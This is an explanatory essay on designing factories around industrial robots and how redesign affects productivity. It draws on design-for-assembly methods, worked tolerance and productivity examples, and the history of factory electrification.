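# Designing factories around robots, and how it affects the pace of industrial productivity

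## What does it mean to design a factory around robots?

Robot-first design means planning a factory or warehouse around what robots do well. This covers the layout, the process and often the product itself, with people used only where they are needed. The alternative is drop-in automation, which means putting a robot into a workplace laid out for people and leaving the rest unchanged. The choice matters because robots still have much less dexterity than people, and almost every workstation designed for a person depends on it. Dexterity here means the ability to reliably handle varied, soft or awkwardly placed objects.

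### What people need from a building

On a conventional assembly line, a conveyor belt carries the half-finished product past a row of workers, each of whom adds a part or two. The line is sized to fit their bodies. *Conveyor belt workstation design*, published by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, recommends a fixed belt height of 1,075 mm for standing work, which suits taller adults, with platforms of up to 265 mm for shorter ones. It limits repeated reaching to 450 mm from the front of the body, so a belt carrying small items should be no wider than 450 mm if people work on one side, or 900 mm if they work on both. The base of the conveyor needs a gap for feet. When the belt moves faster than 10 metres a minute, workers who face it side-on may feel "carsick".

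The Canadian Centre for Occupational Health and Safety gives the same speed limit. In *Conveyors*, it also calls for access from both sides, aisles wide enough to work in, and a bridge wherever people have to cross the belt.

The building around the line also has to meet workers' needs. HSE expects toilets, somewhere to rest and eat, suitable lighting, enough space, and normally a temperature of at least 16°C, or 13°C where the work is strenuous. A conventional warehouse is also designed around people. Pickers walk the aisles with a list and take goods off shelves, so the aisles must fit a person and a cart, and the goods must be within reach. The supplier Hai Robotics describes a Philips small-appliance warehouse in Zhuhai, China, that ran this way on paper lists, with many errors and high staff turnover, until robots began carrying the goods to people at fixed workstations.

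### What a robot is, and what surrounds it

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's statistical body, takes its definition of an industrial robot from an international standard, which Müller (2025) explains in *World Robotics 2025*. An industrial robot is an automatically controlled manipulator that moves in at least three axes. It is reprogrammable, meaning that users can change its motions without altering the hardware, and multipurpose, meaning that they can adapt it to a different job by altering the hardware. The manipulator does not include the tool on its end, so industrial robot statistics do not count the tool. They also exclude the wheeled vehicles that carry goods around warehouses, which the IFR classes as service robots.

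Most industrial robots repeat the same movements every cycle to weld, paint, load a machine or pack a box. A programmer sets those movements by steering the arm through the task with a handheld control. If the part has shifted, the arm usually goes to where the part should have been. Policy Gradients' *The Manufacturing of the Future Won't Be Human-Shaped*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, explains that a factory therefore has to deliver every item to the robot in the same place and orientation. Engineers call this a structured environment, meaning a workplace where the position, shape and order of objects are known in advance.

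A robot cell is the small structured environment around one or more robot arms. It includes the gripper or other tool, the fixtures that clamp the part, the feeders and conveyors that bring it in, the sensors, the controller and usually a fence. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, treats nearly all of this as one machine. According to the equipment maker IDEC, the standard's term "application" covers the robot and its tool, the workpieces, the program and the supporting machinery.

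Systems integration, the work of turning these pieces into a station that runs, accounts for most of the cost. BCG, the consultancy, found in 2015 that the robot's hardware and software made up only a quarter of the cost of an installed spot-welding system. The arm can be bought from a catalogue, but much of the rest is specific to one part in one plant. Someone has to design a gripper for that part, build fixtures, write the program and connect the cell to existing machines. *A Deployment Case Study in Robotic Apparel Automation* (2026) describes the difficulty of making those connections in a sewing plant, where the older machines have no standard interfaces. The cell needs an extra layer of software to read their state and coordinate them with the robot, and the operators need controls they can use without knowing robotics. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) advises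 a separate risk assessment even for two identical cells in the same plant, since one may stand next to a wall and the other next to a walkway.

Having people near a robot also slows it down. Factories usually keep the two apart. OSHA lists fences, interlocked gates and light curtains, which detect anyone crossing a beam, and in most cases the cell stops when somebody enters. When a programmer has to work inside with the power on, the arm moves at no more than 250 mm a second, less than a fifth of walking pace. According to the IFR, shutting down and securing a cell so that a person can go in can cost thousands of dollars per minute.

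Collaborative robots share space with workers. Some slow down or stop as a person approaches, some move only when a worker guides them by hand, and some limit their force so that a collision does not injure anyone. OSHA notes that the force-limited kind usually runs at much lower speeds and loads than its hardware allows. The new ISO 10218 sets limits for force and pressure on contact, and IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* reports that since 7 September 2026 compliance with it has given manufacturers a presumption of conformity with EU machinery law. The standard relaxes the control requirements only for very weak robots. Mixing people and robots therefore means slower work, more floor space or stoppages, and robot-first design is partly an attempt to avoid these losses.

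### One shaver, three factories

Philips has made electric shavers in quite different ways, so they are a good product for comparing degrees of change. Markoff (2012), in *Skilled work, without the worker*, described hundreds of people assembling them with hand tools in Zhuhai. At Drachten in the Netherlands, 128 robot arms in glass cages did the same work with several dozen workers per shift, about a tenth as many as in Zhuhai.

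Suppose a firm tries drop-in automation on the hand-assembly line. It puts a robot arm at the bench where a worker used to pick a motor out of a tray, turn it the right way round and press it into the shaver's housing. The job needs as much dexterity as before, because the arm has to find the motor however it lies and sense when it has seated. Because people work beside it, the arm runs slowly or behind a fence, on a line with little room for one. The line still moves at the pace of its slowest station, so although the firm saves a wage, it probably ships no more shavers.

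The robot-first version changes the product along with the line. *Future-proof assembly concept for high-end shavers*, a text from the robot supplier Omron published by Automatyka Online, explains how the later Drachten plant did this. Philips divided the shaver into three main modules that separate lines could build independently. Thirteen lines, each with five to eight self-contained cells, assembled the three-headed models, so a jam on one line left the others running. More than 200 robots were to work with some 70 flexible feeders. A feeder takes loose parts in bulk, a camera finds the ones lying on it, and the robot arm picks them up, which used to depend on a worker's skill at finding parts in a tray.

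Designers can also make parts easier for robots to handle and assemble. The engineering firm LANPDT's *Industrial Robot Integration* recommends a flat surface to grip, a bevelled edge that guides a part into its hole, and fasteners that all go in from one direction. *Component Influence-Driven Fastener Reduction for Robotic Disassemblability-Aware Design Simplification* (2026), which is about making products easier for robots to take apart, similarly recommends replacing clusters of small screws with a few sturdy joints or snap-fits.

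Omron's text, a sales document, emphasizes the factory's flexibility and says its lines make some 600 product variants. *Consumer goods sector*, from the European manufacturing research association EFFRA, describes the same lines as fast and efficient, but says the measures that keep them stable also make them rigid. The order of assembly steps cannot vary, and parts can differ only slightly in shape. Both accounts can be true if the 600 variants are very similar.

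Markoff's "tenth as many" compares the number of workers at the two factories but not their output, so it cannot show how much more each worker produced. The factories also make different products. Industrial Automation India's *A Future-Proof Assembly Concept for High-End Razors* gives 20 million two-headed shavers a year for the Chinese plant and close to 8 million three-headed ones for Drachten, which had 1,500 employees at a site that also houses research and development.

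A firm could go further and plan the whole building without regular staff. A dark or lights-out factory is a plant or workshop that can run for long periods with nobody on the floor. Its assembly cells might look much like Drachten's, but it would not need the several dozen people per shift, the canteen, the crossing bridges or the heating for comfort. Siemens' *Lights-out factory* says this is easiest for one standard product on a fixed schedule, and suggests a "lights-sparse" plant, with only some areas unstaffed, for other manufacturers.

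The savings on the building come late in the process of automation, because a small crew needs most of the facilities that a large one does. Fang, Tao and Li (2026), in *Capability Thresholds and Manufacturing Topology*, point out that a factory with 70% of its tasks automated still needs break rooms, parking, climate control and safety rules for the people who do the other 30%. They estimate, but have not measured, that the last staff can leave when somewhere between 90% and 98% of tasks are automated.

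They also work through the arithmetic of exceptions, the events that an automated system cannot handle, so that a person has to step in. Let each station succeed with probability $\rho$ on each cycle. A line of $n$ stations then gets through a full cycle without a failure with probability

$$Y = \rho^{n}.$$

With 50 stations at 99% reliability, $Y$ is 0.605, so about two cycles in five go wrong and someone has to stand by constantly. At 99.9%, one cycle in 20 fails, and at 99.99%, one in 200. Fang and colleagues think the last rate is low enough for people to manage the line remotely. That looks optimistic for a fast line. If a shaver comes off every ten seconds, the line would still fail about every 33 minutes, and a remote operator can fix it only if the machines on site can carry out the repair. *The last one turns off the lights*, from the industrial trade fair Hannover Messe, says that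 most such plants are in practice lights-sparse, with people coming in for maintenance, setup, audits and exceptions.

### An old idea under a new name

The label "robot-first" is recent and loosely defined. *Why Industry 4.0 Favors Robot-First Approach*, a trade opinion piece in Supply & Demand Chain Executive, uses it to mean factories designed for humanoid robots, which are general-purpose machines of roughly human shape and reach. This is odd, since the usual argument for humanoids is that they can work in places built for people with little refitting. The piece also claims that 30 to 40% of factory floor space serves human needs, but it gives no source, so the figure is best ignored.

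Engineers have discussed the idea for much longer under other names. The consultancy McKinsey uses "lights out" for production in which machines handle both the manufacturing and the flow of materials. The established term for the product side is design for manufacturing and assembly, a set of rules for making things easier to build. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Designing for Automation Will Be the Next Big Competitive Advantage* argues that firms should move on to design for *automated* manufacturing and assembly because robots need predictable processes. Much of the evidence on robot-first design appears under these older terms.

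### Two kinds of productivity

Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour worked. Total factor productivity is output relative to labour and capital together, so buying more machines does not raise it by itself.

On a hypothetical factory line, ten people make 1,000 shavers an hour, so labour productivity is 100 shavers per hour worked. Each person costs $30 an hour, and the machines cost $100 an hour to own and run. Labour and machines together cost $400 an hour, so the line makes 2.5 shavers per dollar, a rough measure of total factor productivity as long as prices stay fixed.

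Now the firm replaces five of the workers with robots, which raises its machine bill to $250 an hour and leaves output at 1,000. Labour productivity doubles to 200, but labour now costs $150 and total inputs still cost $400, so total factor productivity is unchanged. Conversely, if a better layout let the original ten workers make the same 1,000 shavers with half the machinery, labour productivity would stay at 100 while output per dollar rose by about 14%, to 2.86.

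Advocates of redesign hope for a third result, in which the factory keeps the five workers and the $250 of machines but arranges the line so that the robots run at full speed and seldom wait. If output reaches 1,400, labour productivity is 280 and output per dollar is 3.5, so both measures have risen with the same robots. Policy Gradients makes a related point when it compares humanoids to the electric motors that early factories swapped in for steam engines without changing the floor plan.

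The central question is whether real plants can get that third result, with redesign letting today's robots raise output before they have human-like dexterity. Drachten suggests that they can for a small, rigid product made in the millions. Markoff also quotes a skeptical roboticist, Bran Ferren, who argued that a plant needs people around anyway, and that people are good at wiggling a radiator into place or slipping on a hose. At a solar panel factory in California that Markoff described, robots did all the heavy lifting and almost all the precise work, while people trimmed excess material, threaded wires and drove a handful of screws. Today's robots may be enough if engineers can redesign the product to eliminate those remaining jobs. Otherwise, or if rebuilding plants takes longer than improving robots, the gains will have to wait for more dexterous robots.

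## How can changing the surroundings replace dexterity?

Much of the dexterity in a factory job goes into coping with variation. A worker finds the part, turns it the right way up and wiggles it into place even if it is slightly bent. If somebody removes the variation beforehand, a machine that repeats one movement can do the same job. Engineers know how to remove it for most small, rigid products. Soft products are much harder, and with either kind some of the handwork only moves to another station or company.

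### Adapting the environment to the machine

A designer can build a machine that responds flexibly to whatever it encounters, or can simplify the place where the machine works. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, described this choice in a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage the corporation: "We can adapt organism to environment or environment to organism" (quoted in Langlois 2002, *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*).

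Langlois illustrates this with the crossing of North America. The early explorers walked, because human legs can handle almost any ground. Once enough people wanted to go west, railroad companies laid track so that locomotives, which cannot cross a ditch, could carry heavy loads at high speed. The track was expensive and was worth building only because of the traffic.

Simon thought computers would match human problem-solving within about a decade, but wrote that "we are much further from replacing the eyes, the hands, and the legs". His timetable was far too short, but he was right that physical skills would take longer to automate.

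Economists call the railroad approach environmental control. Car plants use robots to fit windshields, but technicians replace the ones that break on the road. In the plant, every car arrives in the same position with a clean frame, and the new pane is always the same size. A technician has to remove broken glass and old adhesive from a frame that may have rusted.

A robot's envelope is the space it can reach. In *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi (2011) extends the word to surroundings that people have built to suit a machine's limited abilities, and he calls this practice enveloping. His household example is the dishwasher, which sprays plates inside a waterproof box instead of scrubbing them at a sink. In the Financial Times, he wrote that car manufacturers likewise build artificial environments around their robots instead of sending them out into the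 world. Floridi also sees a risk that people will have to adjust to the machines because the machines will not work otherwise. People do this on a small scale when they buy plates to fit the dishwasher, and a factory does it when it drops a product variant because the line cannot handle it.

### Taking out the variation

On the hand-assembly line for shavers, a worker picked a motor out of a tray where it could be lying in any orientation. The simplest change is a tray with motor-shaped pockets, plus a fixture that clamps the shaver's housing in the same place each time. The robot can then move to a fixed point, close its gripper, move to another fixed point and push the motor into the housing.

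A worker or machine has to put the motor into the pocket the right way round. The best time to orient a part is when it is made, since a moulding machine or press releases every piece in a known position. A factory that tips the pieces into a bin then needs a worker, a camera or a vibrating feeder, which shakes parts into line, to find or restore their orientation. Whitney (2004), in *DFA*, an MIT lecture on design for assembly, notes that jams happen most often in the feeder tracks and reports the view of Denso, the Japanese car-parts maker, that perfect parts do not jam.

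A part's shape can make it easier to orient. Whitney advises designers to make a part symmetrical if its orientation does not matter and obviously asymmetrical if it does. Fraunhofer IPA's *Design for Assembly* describes a project for an electric motor manufacturer in which the German research institute's engineers recommended a fully symmetrical sliding bushing, which cannot be inserted the wrong way round.

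Assembly is also easier to automate if every part goes in from above, because the product can sit in one fixture while gravity holds the layers in place. If one screw goes in from below, a worker can turn the product over in a second, but a robot line needs another fixture, another arm or a device to flip it. Whitney quotes a colleague who described the ideal product as one that could be "assembled one-handed by a blind person wearing a boxing glove".

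Removing a part from a product helps more than making the part easier to handle. On an automated line, each part removed also removes a section of the assembly station, with its fixtures and feeders, according to lecture notes from HKUST, a university in Hong Kong. Whitney reports an informal rule at Ford that every part in the product requires about 1,000 parts in the manufacturing equipment. General Motors put the figure at 1,800.

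Designers can also change the joint or the material. To drive a screw, a robot has to pick it up, line it up, start the thread without crossing it and stop at the right tightness. It can fasten a snap-fit, a plastic hook that springs into a slot, with one push. But Whitney describes a team that had to give up screws and switched to snap-fits, then learned that the product had to survive a drop test. It fell apart when they dropped it.

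People need versatile hands partly because they hold so many different tools. A robot does not need one if the factory bolts the tool to the end of its arm. Welding guns, glue nozzles and suction cups all work this way, and automatic screwdrivers get their screws through a hose. According to Whitney, machines even have an advantage with tiny parts because they can use tools like tweezers. Each tool does only one job, though, so the robot must stop to swap tools or the line needs another arm.

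When the objects have to vary, a factory can put them in standard containers so that the robot always handles a box with the same base and grips, though somebody still has to fill and empty it. Chip plants move silicon wafers in standard sealed carriers, and some warehouse robots lift whole shelves without touching the goods on them.

### A pin and a hole

Fixing a part's position never fixes it exactly, and a small error can stop an assembly. Suppose, with invented but plausible numbers, that a robot has to push a 9.9 mm pin into a 10 mm hole in a plastic housing. The pin goes straight in if its centre lies within 0.05 mm of the hole's centre. The moulding may put the hole 0.10 mm from its place on the drawing, the fixture may hold the housing 0.05 mm out, and the arm may stop 0.05 mm from its target. In the worst case these errors add up to

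$$0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.20 \text{ mm},$$

four times what the hole allows.

Errors usually cancel to some extent. If they are independent, engineers combine them as the square root of the sum of squares:

$$\sqrt{0.10^2 + 0.05^2 + 0.05^2} \approx 0.12 \text{ mm}.$$

This is still more than twice the allowance. If each figure represents three standard deviations of a normal distribution in both sideways directions, the pin goes into the hole on only about 53% of attempts.

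The firm could buy more accuracy. To succeed 9,999 times in 10,000, it would need the housing, the fixture and the arm all to be about 3.5 times as accurate. A much cheaper remedy is a chamfer, a bevel around the rim of the hole. A chamfer 0.5 mm wide catches the pin as long as its centre is within

$$0.05 + 0.50 = 0.55 \text{ mm},$$

almost three times the worst case in any one direction.

The chamfer helps only if something can shift sideways. In the worst case, the pin must slide 0.15 mm sideways as it moves down the slope, while the arm keeps to its original path. If the arm has a stiffness of 300 newtons per millimetre, the pin presses on the housing with 45 newtons, about the weight of 4.5 kg, and may scratch or crack the plastic. With a flexible wrist that has a stiffness of 10 newtons per millimetre, the force is 1.5 newtons.

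It is hard for a robot arm to sense contact and correct itself in time, as Whitney (2004) calculates in *Rigid Part Mating*, an MIT lecture. For a pin moving at 10 inches a second with an error of 0.05 inches (about 1.3 mm), the arm would have to respond at about 50 cycles per second, which he says no robot arm with a useful reach can do. The required torque grows as $ML^2/T^2$, where $M$ is the mass being moved, $L$ is the arm's length and $T$ is the time allowed for the movement. Using rough figures for his own body, Whitney estimated that moving the whole arm takes about 85 times as much torque as moving the hand alone in the same time, which is why people make fine adjustments with their fingers and wrists.

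The classic solution is a springy wrist called a remote centre compliance, invented in the 1970s. It has no motors and, in its basic form, no sensors. It lets the pin shift sideways without tilting, and tilt about its own tip without shifting. A sideways push from the chamfer therefore slides the pin over the hole, and a twist from the walls of the hole straightens it.

A tilted pin can wedge in the hole, and pushing harder won't drive it in. According to Whitney's analysis, this can happen when the tilt exceeds $c/\mu$, where $c$ is the clearance divided by the hole's diameter and $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction. Here $c$ is 0.01, so if $\mu$ is 0.2, the limit is 0.05 radians, or nearly 3 degrees. Reducing the clearance from 0.1 mm to 0.01 mm would lower the limit to 0.3 degrees.

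Haskiya (2000) says in a doctoral thesis that where neither part has a chamfer, the robot needs complicated and expensive devices to make up for the misalignment. Laowattana points out in *Analysis of Task Constraints for Three Dimensional Insertion* that the springy wrist can also save money by allowing less accurate fixtures. Whitney's general rule is to plan large movements so that errors do not arise, but to expect errors in small ones and make the part go in anyway. A skilled worker does this by feel, but for suitable parts the geometry of the chamfer and wrist can do it instead.

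### Scoring a design

Geoffrey Boothroyd and Peter Dewhurst, engineers at the University of Rhode Island, turned the advice on part count and handling into a score. The Boothroyd-Dewhurst index, also called the design-for-assembly index, is

$$E = \frac{N_{\min} \times 3 \text{ s}}{T},$$

where $N_{\min}$ is the smallest number of parts the product could have and $T$ is the estimated time to assemble it by hand. Three seconds is roughly the least time a worker needs to pick up and place one part. PALNI's *Example DFMA Analysis Using DFA Index*, a textbook chapter, gives it as 2.93 seconds. It uses the same $N_{\min}$ before and after a redesign, so that the score improves only when the assembly time falls.

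To find $N_{\min}$, the designer checks whether each part moves relative to the parts already in place, has to be of a different material, or has to be separate so that the other parts can be put in or taken out. A part that meets none of these conditions is a candidate for merging with its neighbour, as screws and washers almost always are.

In 1987 Boothroyd, in *Design for Assembly*, applied the questions to a small product with three pieces of sheet metal, a spindle and 20 fasteners. The 24 parts could become two: a single, more complicated piece of sheet metal, and a spindle that snapped into it. He put the cost of hand assembly at 98 cents for the original design and 92% less, about 8 cents, for the new one. He does not give the times, but another example in the same article implies a labour cost of about $30 an hour, which makes 98 cents about 117 seconds and 8 cents about 9.4. The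 index before the redesign is

$$E = \frac{2 \times 3}{117} \approx 5\%,$$

and afterwards it is

$$E = \frac{2 \times 3}{9.4} \approx 64\%.$$

In Whitney's lecture on design for assembly, scores range from 5% for a clumsy design to 30% for a good one, so this is an extreme case. His lecture also describes a heavy-duty staple gun that went from 17% to 25%, and could reach 30% only with some risk to how well it worked. A cheap staple gun scored 31%, and Whitney asks his students whether it is a better staple gun. Redford (1984) reported in *Design for assembly* that redesigning existing products could cut assembly costs by 20 to 50%, a more realistic range than Boothroyd's 92%.

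The index is also a rough measure. Summers and Mocko (2012) had a class of engineering students estimate the assembly time of a clicker pen with the Boothroyd-Dewhurst method, and the estimates ranged from 23.64 to 44.89 seconds. With the same minimum part count, the highest index would be almost twice the lowest, a bigger difference than the staple gun's improvement. Boothroyd's twelvefold change is much larger than this variation.

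Boothroyd concluded that automation becomes harder to justify as a product's design improves. The changes that make a product easy for a robot to assemble make it easy for a person too. In his example, robots would have cut the cost of assembling the original 24 parts by 61%, or about 60 cents per unit, which is $120,000 a year at the 200,000 units he assumed. Once the product had only two parts, robots would save about 4 cents per unit, or $8,000 a year.

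He and Dewhurst sold the method as a commercial product, and the costs are estimates at 1980s prices. Even so, the example shows why it is hard to credit robots with the gains from a robot-first plant. After the redesign, one worker could assemble about twelve times as many units without a robot. A robot might still be worth having if workers are scarce, the owner wants to run the plant at night or volumes are very large, but most of the gain in labour productivity would come from the redesign.

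Another weakness of the index for this purpose is that its times are for human hands. Manufacturing Business Technology argues that such methods favour designs that suit adaptable people. Whitney notes that people, unlike machines, can easily turn a product over or spot a bad part at a glance. These jobs may add little to the index while adding another station to a robot line.

### Cloth and wires

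In the pin example, the part has a definite shape and is only slightly out of place. Fabric has no definite shape, so if a robot lifts one corner of a cotton panel, the rest folds. The panel can also stretch as the machine pulls it under the needle. A sewing-machine operator keeps realigning the two edges by hand until the seam is finished.

One solution is to make the cloth stiff while the robot handles it. In 2016 the American start-up Sewbo stiffened fabric with a plastic that dissolves in water, had an ordinary robot arm guide the pieces through a sewing machine to make a T-shirt, and then washed the plastic out. The extra steps of applying and removing the plastic have to cost less than the sewing labour they replace, and most clothing factories are in countries where wages are low.

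Some makers of underwear and sportswear bond seams with an adhesive film that melts under a heated press, so nobody has to steer two edges past a needle. The panels still have to lie in exactly the right place before the press closes, and a bonded seam feels and stretches differently from a sewn one. Clothing factories also use fixtures. A worker lays a pocket and a shirt front in a clamp, and the machine sews around the edge on its own. The worker no longer has to steer the cloth but still has to pick it up and lay it out.

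Knitting a whole sweater in one piece is the most complete redesign, because it leaves almost nothing to sew. It is the textile version of Boothroyd's single piece of sheet metal. This works for knitwear, but woven shirts and jeans are still made from flat panels that somebody has to join.

A car's wire harness is difficult for similar reasons. It is a branching bundle of wires, connectors and clips that carries power and signals. Machines cut the wires and crimp metal terminals onto the ends. Workers then typically lay the wires out on a large pegboard, tape them into branches and push the terminals into connectors. On the car assembly line, other workers pull the harness through openings in the body and press each connector until it clicks. Manufacturing Business Technology lists cables among the things that people handle by instinct and robots fail at. A harness is harder to handle than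 a single cable because each branch can hang differently every time and the wires vary with the options the buyer chose.

Carmakers can redesign a car's wiring so that it takes less handwork to install. They can put small controllers in different parts of the car, so that most wires run only to the nearest one, and they can fit the wiring into a door or dashboard on a bench before attaching that part to the body. A 2019 Tesla patent application described a wiring system intended for robots to install. Changes like these involve the car's electronics as well as its assembly, so they have to wait for a new model.

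Suppliers in countries with lower wages do much of the handwork on wiring harnesses. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Volkswagen and BMW had to halt some production at German plants with hundreds of robots because they could not get harnesses that workers in Ukraine assembled by hand on pegboards.

### Where the handwork goes

A carmaker's figures for output per worker leave out those people at the pegboards. The same problem affects any claim that redesign has removed the need for dexterity. Suppose ten people make 1,000 shavers an hour, and four of them only put parts into trays. If the supplier starts delivering the parts already in trays, the plant needs only six people, and its output per worker rises from 100 to 167 shavers an hour. But if the supplier has hired four people to load the trays, the total amount of labor hasn't changed. Productivity figures based on value added correct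 for some of this because they subtract the cost of purchased parts, but headcount comparisons do not.

Some handwork disappears altogether, such as fitting the 20 fasteners that Boothroyd's redesign eliminated. Another of his examples was a cylinder base made of machined parts that took a worker 357 seconds to bolt together. He proposed replacing them with a single casting, which would eliminate the assembly work and reduce the estimated cost from $128.33 to $51.87. Assembly accounted for only $2.98 of the original cost, so nearly all of the saving would come from the parts. The foundry would have more work, though. Whitney notes that merging parts generally shifts work, along with responsibility for quality, from assembly to fabrication.

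Changing the surroundings usually reduces handwork without eliminating it. A worker might need six seconds to pick up a motor and press it into a housing, but only two to drop it into a pocket in a tray for a robot to pick up. That removes two-thirds of the handwork, and the worker can fill the trays during the day for the robot to use at night. The worker can also stand well away from the robot, so the arm does not have to slow down.

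Redesign also creates work. Langlois compares an assembly line to a railroad, which is fast because it has little variation, and is therefore vulnerable to any that remains. Firms protect such a line with people who can deal with surprises, such as maintenance workers, toolmakers and inspectors. An investor writes in Manufacturing Business Technology that most factories have underused robots and large manual stations for rework and exceptions. The column gives no figures to support "most", but the description fits Langlois's account.

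Low volume is a common reason for leaving a task to people, even when engineers know how to automate it. Boothroyd assumed 200,000 units a year for robot assembly and 2.4 million for high-speed dedicated machines. Whitney quotes a statistical model in which the mould for a plastic part starts at $22,500 and takes at least 13 weeks, before any allowance for its size or complexity. A firm that builds a few hundred machine tools a year does better with standard parts and screws. Other firms cannot redesign the things they handle. A warehouse cannot add chamfers to the products its customers buy, and a poultry plant has to handle chickens that vary in size and shape.

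Even a more human-like robot would depend partly on its surroundings. Malik, Masood and Brem (2023), in *Intelligent humanoids in manufacturing to address worker shortage and skill gaps*, simulated a cell in which people and humanoid robots assembled a medical ventilator. They gave a robot a task only if it could hold the part, the parts arrived in an orderly way, fitting them needed no precise adjustment, the joint was easy and the job was safe. Robots got 40% of the work time and people got 60%. The researchers rated the tasks by judgement, and no real robot did the assembly, so the split is only a guess. But most of the conditions concern the product and how it reaches the robot, which a designer can change.

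Repair is the hardest work to redesign, because it happens after the product has left the factory's controlled environment. *Jamming problems and the effects of compliance in dual peg hole disassembly* (Goli, 2024) notes that researchers have paid much less attention to taking pegs out of holes than to putting them in, although the parts can jam and wedge in both directions. Some changes that make assembly easier also make repair harder. A technician can undo a screw but may have to break a glued seam or a snap-fit, and if a casting cracks, there is no single piece to replace. Designers can use joints that are as easy to take apart as to put together, but products that need repair will still be worn, dirty and different from one another.

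## What happened when factories were rebuilt around new machines before?

The closest precedent for robot-first design is electrification. American factories got their first electric motors in the 1880s, but manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s, after many owners had changed their buildings and layouts to suit the motors. General Motors in the 1980s and Tesla in 2017 attempted a similar change with robots, and both produced far less than planned in the first months.

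### From shafts to wires

In a nineteenth-century factory, one steam engine or water wheel usually drove every machine. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes the metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried power from the shafts down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts regardless of the order of the work. Every shaft turned all day even if only a few machines were running, and a breakdown could stop a whole room or the whole factory. Building several floors above one engine kept the shafts short, but fire could spread through the holes cut for belts between floors.

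At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. In 1895 a single motor drove 1,200 looms at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut. The mill could draw its power from a dam upriver, but the machines stayed where they were.

In the 1890s some firms adopted group drive, in which each motor turns a short shaft that serves one group of machines. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors to turn about a mile of shafting. Each department could stop its machines without affecting other departments. Its shaft could also point in any direction, which let the Keating Wheel Company build a factory in 1897 with six wings at right angles to the main building. Devine says group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. But fuel for power was only about 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so even the largest savings came to less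 than 1% of those costs.

Unit drive gave each machine its own motor. It needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load, while a shared motor only had to meet the group's average. But firms could put a machine anywhere they could run a wire, so they could arrange machines in the order of the work and move materials through without doubling back. Removing the shafts also made room for overhead cranes, and a failed motor stopped only one machine.

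Unit drive also changed factory buildings. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) explains that firms could put a factory on a single storey and lay it out in a line that followed the flow of materials. They could also build lighter walls and roofs, because these no longer had to hold up heavy shafts. Unit drive freed space in existing buildings too, and the US Government Printing Office found room for 40 more presses without adding any floor area.

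F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, told engineers in 1901 that driving machines with electric motors often raised output by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. He was summarizing manufacturers' own reports, and firms with disappointing results were probably less likely to report them.

### Why the gains took forty years

Devine's figures for US manufacturing show how far productivity gains lagged behind the spread of motors. Both productivity columns are indexed to 100 in 1879.

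| Year | Electric motors' share of power for machinery | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

By 1919 electric motors supplied more than half of factories' power, yet output per hour had grown by only 12% in ten years and output per unit of capital had fallen. Over the next ten years output per hour rose by 72% and output per unit of capital by about half. David and Wright estimate that total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, so the cause must have affected nearly all of manufacturing.

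The best-known explanation for why factories were slow to electrify comes from the economist Paul David's 1990 article *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Its main claim, quoted in Pethokoukis (2023), *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, is that it was unprofitable for owners to replace "still serviceable manufacturing plants". An old steam-driven mill could compete with a better one because its owner had already paid for it. David added that the new factories needed architects and electrical engineers who knew how to design them, and they could learn this only by working out the details in many different plants. Economists call this pattern, in which firms invest in reorganizing well before output rises, a productivity J-curve.

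The machines also had to change. Toolmakers designed them for belts, and in 1904 an engineer named F. B. Duncan called for "a complete re-design of present machine tools" around the motor. A 1928 textbook still described building the motor into the tool as only a trend. As late as 1926 a General Electric engineer recommended group drive for many uses, and one shoe factory in Maine used an electric motor to turn its line shafts until 1962.

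Other things also changed in the 1920s. David and Wright point out that electricity from utilities had become much cheaper in real terms since about 1914. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and real hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70% higher than a decade before, so owners had a strong reason to save labour. They also had money to invest in new plants. Ford had been openly teaching other firms how its assembly line worked. The national figures are consistent with new layouts having caused the surge, but they cannot separate the effect of the layouts from the effects of cheap power, high wages and the assembly line.

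### Evidence from individual mills

Records of individual factories could separate these causes better, but few survive from the period. In *Gains from Factory Electrification*, Damron (2025) instead used the yearly reports that North Carolina published on each cotton mill. He followed 714 mills between 1905 and 1926, as the share using electricity rose from 5% to 83%. He compared each mill with itself before and after it electrified, so he could rule out that electric mills did better only because they had always had better managers.

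Electrification raised a mill's output per worker by about 10% and its total factor productivity by about 9%, relative to mills that did not electrify. Electrified mills were no more likely to run a night shift, and their cloth and yarn were not measurably better. They had more spindles and horsepower per worker, but that explained little of the gain. Damron concludes that the mills must have arranged their machines more efficiently. He inferred this by elimination because the state's reports did not include floor plans.

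Some mills added electricity while keeping steam or water power, which makes them a rough historical equivalent of drop-in automation. Damron found that mills running entirely on electricity produced about 11% more per worker than mills without it. The mixed mills produced only about 1% more, and that 1% could easily be chance. This evidence is weaker than his main result because it compares different mills instead of following the same mills over time. The mixed mills also had nearly twice the output of mills without electricity, so they may have differed in other ways. Still, the pattern fits what one would expect if the gains depended on removing the old shafts.

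New mills could adopt electricity more easily, and nearly all that opened after 1915 had it from the start. Of the 136 that entered the business after 1919, only 19 did not use it, and three of those had bought an old factory. In other industries, Damron could follow some plants between 1915 and 1920. Electrifying raised their output per worker by less than half the raw gap between electric and non-electric plants. He thinks established plants gained less because they could not be fully redesigned, although part of the raw gap may come from better firms choosing electricity.

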